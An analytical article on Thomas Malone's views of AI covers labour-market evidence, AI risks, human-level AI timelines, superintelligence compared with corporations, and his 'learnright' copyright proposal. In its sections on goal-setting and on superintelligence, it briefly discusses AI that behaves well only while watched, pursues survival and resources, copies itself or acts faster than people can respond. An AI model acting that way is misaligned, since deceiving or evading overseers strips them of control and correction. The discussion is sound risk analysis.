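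The economist John Cochrane objected that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". His objection is stronger if jobs change slowly, because policymakers then have time to learn. But it is a stronger objection to steering the technology than to Malone's proposals for workers, because better schools and income insurance would be useful even if AI turned out to be disappointing.

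The statement is harder to reconcile with his reason for relaxing in 2018, which was that this wave of automation would probably resemble earlier ones. A transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution would be the sharp break that the 2020 brief set aside. By signing, Malone accepted that such a break is possible within ten years. His signature doesn't show how likely he thinks it is, but if the chance is even one in ten, "relax" is no longer good advice.

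### The evidence so far

Malone told people not to expect mass unemployment, and it has not arrived. HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) that US unemployment was 4.0%, though hiring had stalled. The bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with more than 150 million workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman also estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend.

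These two figures don't show that AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed. As CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Goldman's analysis, points out, the layoff count includes only cuts that companies publicly blamed on AI, and the construction jobs may disappear once the buildings are finished. If Malone is right that struggling companies like to blame AI, the count includes some cuts that AI didn't cause. It also misses cuts that companies made because of AI without saying so, and jobs that disappeared because companies stopped hiring.

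Much of the damage seems to be in hiring. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that unemployment among early-career technology workers has risen above the average for their industry. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites an August Stanford study that found employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19% below its expected level. Malone's 2018 proposals were mostly for people who had lost a job, so people who never got a first one may need something different, such as the apprenticeships that the 2020 brief recommended.

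Low unemployment may also be a poor guide to what comes next. Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically made automation layoffs during downturns, and the bank thinks AI could displace one worker in 11, as Lichtenberg reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). If that pattern holds, the effect would stay hidden until the next recession, and Malone's claim that change comes slowly would look right for years before proving wrong for the workers who suddenly lost their jobs.

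Malone's most optimistic claim, that new jobs will outnumber lost ones, has little support among economists. In a mid-2026 Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, eight expected AI to make no net difference to the number of jobs, five expected a net loss and three a net gain, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The sample is tiny, but most of the economists didn't expect mass job losses either.

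The Remote Labor Index is the strongest reason to doubt that change will stay slow. It measures how often AI agents match or beat a human professional's work on freelance projects that clients had paid for. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a sixteen-fold rise in about thirteen months, on whole projects rather than the single activities in Malone's ontology.

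Malone's comment to The Guardian was about how fast jobs change, and jobs can lag far behind what AI can do. Only about a quarter of US companies use AI, according to CFi.CN's summary. The best agent still fails on more than half of the projects, so a client has to check its work or hire someone who can. But a freelancer who lives on such projects is in a worse position than the bank tellers were, because the project is most of the freelancer's job.

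## What dangers does Malone see in AI, and what does he propose?

Malone told Asian Management Insights that he is optimistic about computers in the long run but sees no guarantee that they will make things better. Besides AI's effect on jobs, he worries about fake news, addictive social media feeds, "killer robots" and shifts of power between superminds.

### Dangers within and between groups

Fake news is the simplest case. A democracy combines its voters' beliefs into a decision. Computers can improve that decision by bringing in more knowledge, but they can also make it worse by spreading false stories, even if every vote is counted correctly.

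Malone traces addictive feeds to two superminds that share the same software. People who talk to each other on a social network form a community, while the company that runs the network sells their attention in an advertising market. The filtering algorithms often maximise advertising revenue rather than the quality of users' experience, and some users become addicted. Because the algorithms already do what the company wants, more capable ones could make the problem worse. Malone therefore suggests subscriptions, which would change the business model rather than the technology.

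Weapons and shifts of power fall under Malone's fifth form of supermind, the ecosystem, in which whoever has the most power prevails. Countries compete in markets, culture and war, and corporations, governments, voters and communities compete within each country. Malone thinks computers will change the balance of power in good ways, such as spreading innovations quickly, and bad ones, such as killer robots, but he doesn't say which superminds he expects to gain. One reason to worry is that a government that needs fewer soldiers, or a company that needs fewer staff, depends less on people who might refuse to cooperate.

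The ontology of work activities provides a more systematic way to look for risks. Cai and colleagues went through its upper levels and picked out four activities:

- *Create information*: Social media already spreads misinformation, and AI can now produce more of it.
- *Provide information*: A chatbot's answer can be correct and still help someone build an atomic or biological weapon.
- *Sell*: People increasingly ask chatbots about products. Should a chatbot have to disclose which sponsors affect its recommendations?
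- *Decide*: AI will help people make all kinds of decisions. Should it have to follow something like truth-in-advertising laws or, when it acts as a therapist, a professional code of conduct?

The lower levels of the ontology show more specific risks. For a robot that can put clothes on a body, the ontology lists dressing patients, children, shop mannequins and corpses as possible uses. A mistake that would only tear a mannequin's sleeve could injure a patient.

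Cai and colleagues call their four examples a tiny subset of the issues, and they leave open whether governments, companies or community norms should deal with these issues. A checklist of activities is probably best for finding misuse and accidents in recognisable kinds of work. It is less suited to the danger that an AI system might pursue its own goals, because the system could do so while writing code, sending emails and renting servers, which all look like ordinary work.

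### How far away is human-level AI?

In 2018 Malone told Baskin that human-level AI, with the general range of human mental abilities, was probably many decades away. The most advanced programs could do only specialised tasks, such as recognising faces or playing *Jeopardy!*, while any normal five-year-old could learn many different kinds of things. He thought science fiction misleads people because it is much easier to imagine a computer as smart as a person than to build one.

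Two founders of Google DeepMind now expect something like it within a few years. Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Shane Legg provisionally puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

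Hassabis and Legg co-founded a company that is trying to build such a system, so they are not neutral forecasters. But Malone's main reason for expecting a long wait no longer holds. In 2024 he told Asian Management Insights that ChatGPT could converse intelligently about "an amazing range of topics", which does not sound like the specialised programs he described in 2018.

His later comments are mostly about how fast AI will change things. On the MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast, he compared generative AI with the internet in 1999, when people were right about almost everything that would happen but wrong to expect it the next year. Much of it took 10 or 20 years, because organisations are slow to change and people need time to learn new skills. These delays could continue for a while after human-level AI arrived, though they matter less for work that AI agents can do without waiting for an organisation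 to change. In July he signed "We Must Act Now", a statement that refers to "radically more powerful" AI, which could mean human-level AI or something well short of it.

There is little evidence of whether Malone thinks AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. He mentions neither in the 2024 interview, and neither is among the ontology paper's four examples. *Superminds* has a chapter called "Risks of artificial intelligence", which follows chapters on corporate strategy and climate change in a part about problems that superminds can help to solve. But the chapter's title and position don't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. MIT Sloan's page on him lists a 2023 article in Mind and Iron with the headline "AI means sharing our planet with a new form of intelligence", a statement that people with opposite views on extinction could agree with.

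### Will people still set the goals?

Malone told Asian Management Insights that however much computers can accomplish, "we will probably still want humans" to set their goals and to judge the results by human values. People would manage computers as well as other people.

This claim is about what people will want, which may differ from what happens. In Malone's own account of ecosystems, the fittest survive. A company whose managers approve every goal could lose to a competitor that lets computers choose most of its goals, even if the managers at both companies would prefer to stay in charge.

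So far, people seem to keep some of this role for themselves. Cai and colleagues found no AI applications whose main activity was authorising, assigning or giving orders. They suggest this may reflect human preferences, worries about accountability and organisational norms. But their software data predate the latest AI agents, which are much more capable.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows how small the human role can become. In September 2026 the company published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is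 right, people contributed much more than the question.

Even on OpenAI's account, people set the goal, because mathematicians had posed the problem long before. The agents also fit Malone's definition of a supermind, whose members can all be computers. But his advice to start with a human group and add computers doesn't apply very well here, because the group was almost entirely computers and nobody could have read everything that 10,000 agents wrote in 88 hours.

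Nobody had to, because a computer could check the proof, but most work has no such check. Malone said on the podcast that his team had found it surprisingly hard to evaluate advertising copy, short stories and images. MIT Sloan's *Seeing real value from AI* describes a paper arguing that the economic value of AI depends on closing the gap between what it can do and what people can verify. This gap is more worrying because, in the experiments on people working with AI, those who were worse than the AI at a task also seemed to be bad at knowing when to overrule it. If that is generally true, people will be least reliable at judging AI's work on the tasks where it is most capable.

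Setting a goal also doesn't ensure that a system will pursue it. People may choose a poor measure of what they want, as when a company sets its feed to maximise the time users spend on the site and users become addicted. Training may also produce a system that learns a different goal and behaves well only while people are checking. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival, because these help achieve nearly any goal.

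Malone said on the podcast that employees, too, have their own incentives and their own ideas about what to do. One could see a misaligned AI as another member of the group that doesn't follow orders. But managers influence people through pay, reputation and the threat of dismissal. These work because people care about them, and an AI system might not.

### Is a superintelligence like a company?

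People have lived with powerful organisations for centuries. If a superintelligent AI were much like a large company, perhaps laws, competitors and public opinion could restrain it too.

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster, quality superintelligence thinks better, and collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, companies come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any current human group.

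The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the two in more detail in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Companies greatly outperform individuals when many people can work on separate parts of a task. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could. But a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. When Garry Kasparov played chess against "the World", a large group of players, Kasparov won. Hiring more people doesn't make an organisation think faster, and companies rarely improve how they think. Very few have set up internal prediction markets, for instance, perhaps because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. (Malone recommends these markets, so he might regard this as a reason to redesign companies.)

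Yudkowsky rejects the inference that superintelligence would be no more dangerous than companies are. His argument depends on companies being made up of people. Tobacco companies have done great harm, but their staff would still object to a plan that killed everyone, including themselves. Executives can go to prison for what their company does, and each company faces governments and competitors whose members are about as clever as its own and think at the same speed. A superintelligent AI might copy itself, cooperate perfectly with the copies, improve its own algorithms and act before anyone could respond.

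This compares a company made of people with an AI that has no people in it. Robert Miles makes the same simplification in the video *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation?*, where he assumes that companies don't use AI, to keep the comparison from becoming recursive. Malone's concept also covers companies that combine people and AI. A company that replaces most of its staff with AI agents can work faster and add workers by copying them. It also loses employees who might refuse an order, resign or tell a journalist. The more of its staff it replaces, the less we can infer about its safety from the history of ordinary companies.

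The supermind view helps people ask who at such a company has the authority to stop the agents, whether that person would lose money by doing so, and whether a regulator or a competitor could notice a problem in time. The answers depend on how people organise the group and can change without any advance in AI. But people have to study a particular model to find out whether it will do what its managers ask.

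### Learnright

Malone's most detailed policy proposal on AI concerns a shift of power already under way, from people who write, draw and compose to companies that train AI on their work. He often points out that ChatGPT depends on pages that people wrote, which raises the question of whether those people should share in the proceeds.

Malone raised the idea of a "learnright" on a panel at MIT in March 2023, and Bloomberg Law published an article about it that June, according to MIT Sloan's page. Pasquale, Malone and Ting developed the idea into a proposal for a new legal right in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (2025). Malone and Pasquale restated it for a wider audience in July 2026 in *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright.'*

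Copyright generally stops people from copying a work without permission but lets them learn from it. Malone and Pasquale argue that this arrangement relied on the limits of human learning. No person could memorise thousands of artists' works and instantly produce variations on them, but an AI system can, and its output competes with the originals. AI companies reply that training is fair use, an exception in US law that permits some unlicensed copying. RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?* counts at least 128 American lawsuits about AI and copyright, most of them over training.

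Pasquale and colleagues would give US copyright owners a seventh exclusive right, the right to license AI training, while human learning would remain free. Some other scholars want courts to reject the fair use defence, and others would compensate creators through levies or compulsory licences.

Under this system, creators who want protection would register their works, and AI companies would need permission to train on anything in the register. Brokers would gather many works and sell blanket licences. One broker might represent news publishers and another novelists. Supply and demand would set the price, and the brokers would pass the money on to the creators. Malone and Pasquale model the system on ASCAP, which collects royalties from radio stations and venues and distributes them to songwriters and music publishers.

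To enforce the right, they propose audits of training data, rewards for employees who report unlicensed use, and penalties well above the cost of a licence. The auditors would check only what a model was trained on, so no one would have to work out which of millions of works influenced a particular answer.

### Would creators benefit?

Before the law article appeared, Carrier and Slater (2025), in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, had argued against training licences in general. One of their objections is that finding all the copyright owners would be expensive, and the largest technology companies could best afford it. No complete register of owners exists, most books still in copyright are out of print, and people who comment on Reddit own the rights to their comments.

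Learnright's opt-in register would address much of this, because a company could train on unregistered works without looking for their owners. Malone and Pasquale also say that small startups would pay proportionally less. But Google and Meta would keep another advantage that Carrier and Slater describe. The two companies' terms of service already let them train on what billions of people post. A startup would have to buy licences for comparable material or do without it.

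Market concentration is a problem among the sellers too. Universal Music Group owns the publishing rights to over 5 million songs, and Getty says it has 625 million images and other items, so Carrier and Slater expect most of the fees to go to companies like these. RightsTech adds that a broker representing every major news publisher could charge almost whatever it liked. Courts supervised ASCAP and its competitor BMI for decades because of concern about this kind of pricing power, so ASCAP is an awkward model for a scheme meant to avoid heavy-handed intervention. If there were only a few large buyers, they could push prices down instead.

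The payments might also be very small. Carrier and Slater give the example of Stability AI, which was worth about $1 billion when its image generator, trained on more than 2 billion images, became popular. Dividing the company's entire value among those images would yield a one-time payment of about 50 cents per image. By contrast, authors will generally get about $1,500 per work from their $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic. These averages depend heavily on how many works share the money, so a register limited to valuable works could pay more for each one.

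But Pasquale and colleagues expect reasonable prices partly because AI can learn from so many sources, and having so many sources also lets a company turn down anyone who asks for too much. The owner of a unique archive might earn good money from learnright, but an illustrator whose work resembles that of thousands of others probably wouldn't. If the illustrator refused a licence, a model could still learn a similar style elsewhere.

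Malone and Pasquale answer sceptics who think collective licensing would be too cumbersome by arguing that workable payment schemes have emerged for many earlier technologies. They also appeal to unjust enrichment, the legal principle that someone who benefits unfairly at another's expense should make restitution. This principle supports paying creators, but it doesn't show how to run the scheme.

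RightsTech finds several important details missing from the law article. The article contains no draft statute defining "learning", and doesn't explain what would happen to a trained model when a licence expired, or whether learnright would still apply if the Supreme Court ruled that training is fair use. It also doesn't settle whether the right would cover retrieval, where a system looks up a document while answering a question. This matters a great deal to news publishers, one of the groups the proposal is meant to help, because a chatbot that summarises this morning's story has usually retrieved it. A right that covered only training would leave out much of the AI use that is drawing their readers away.
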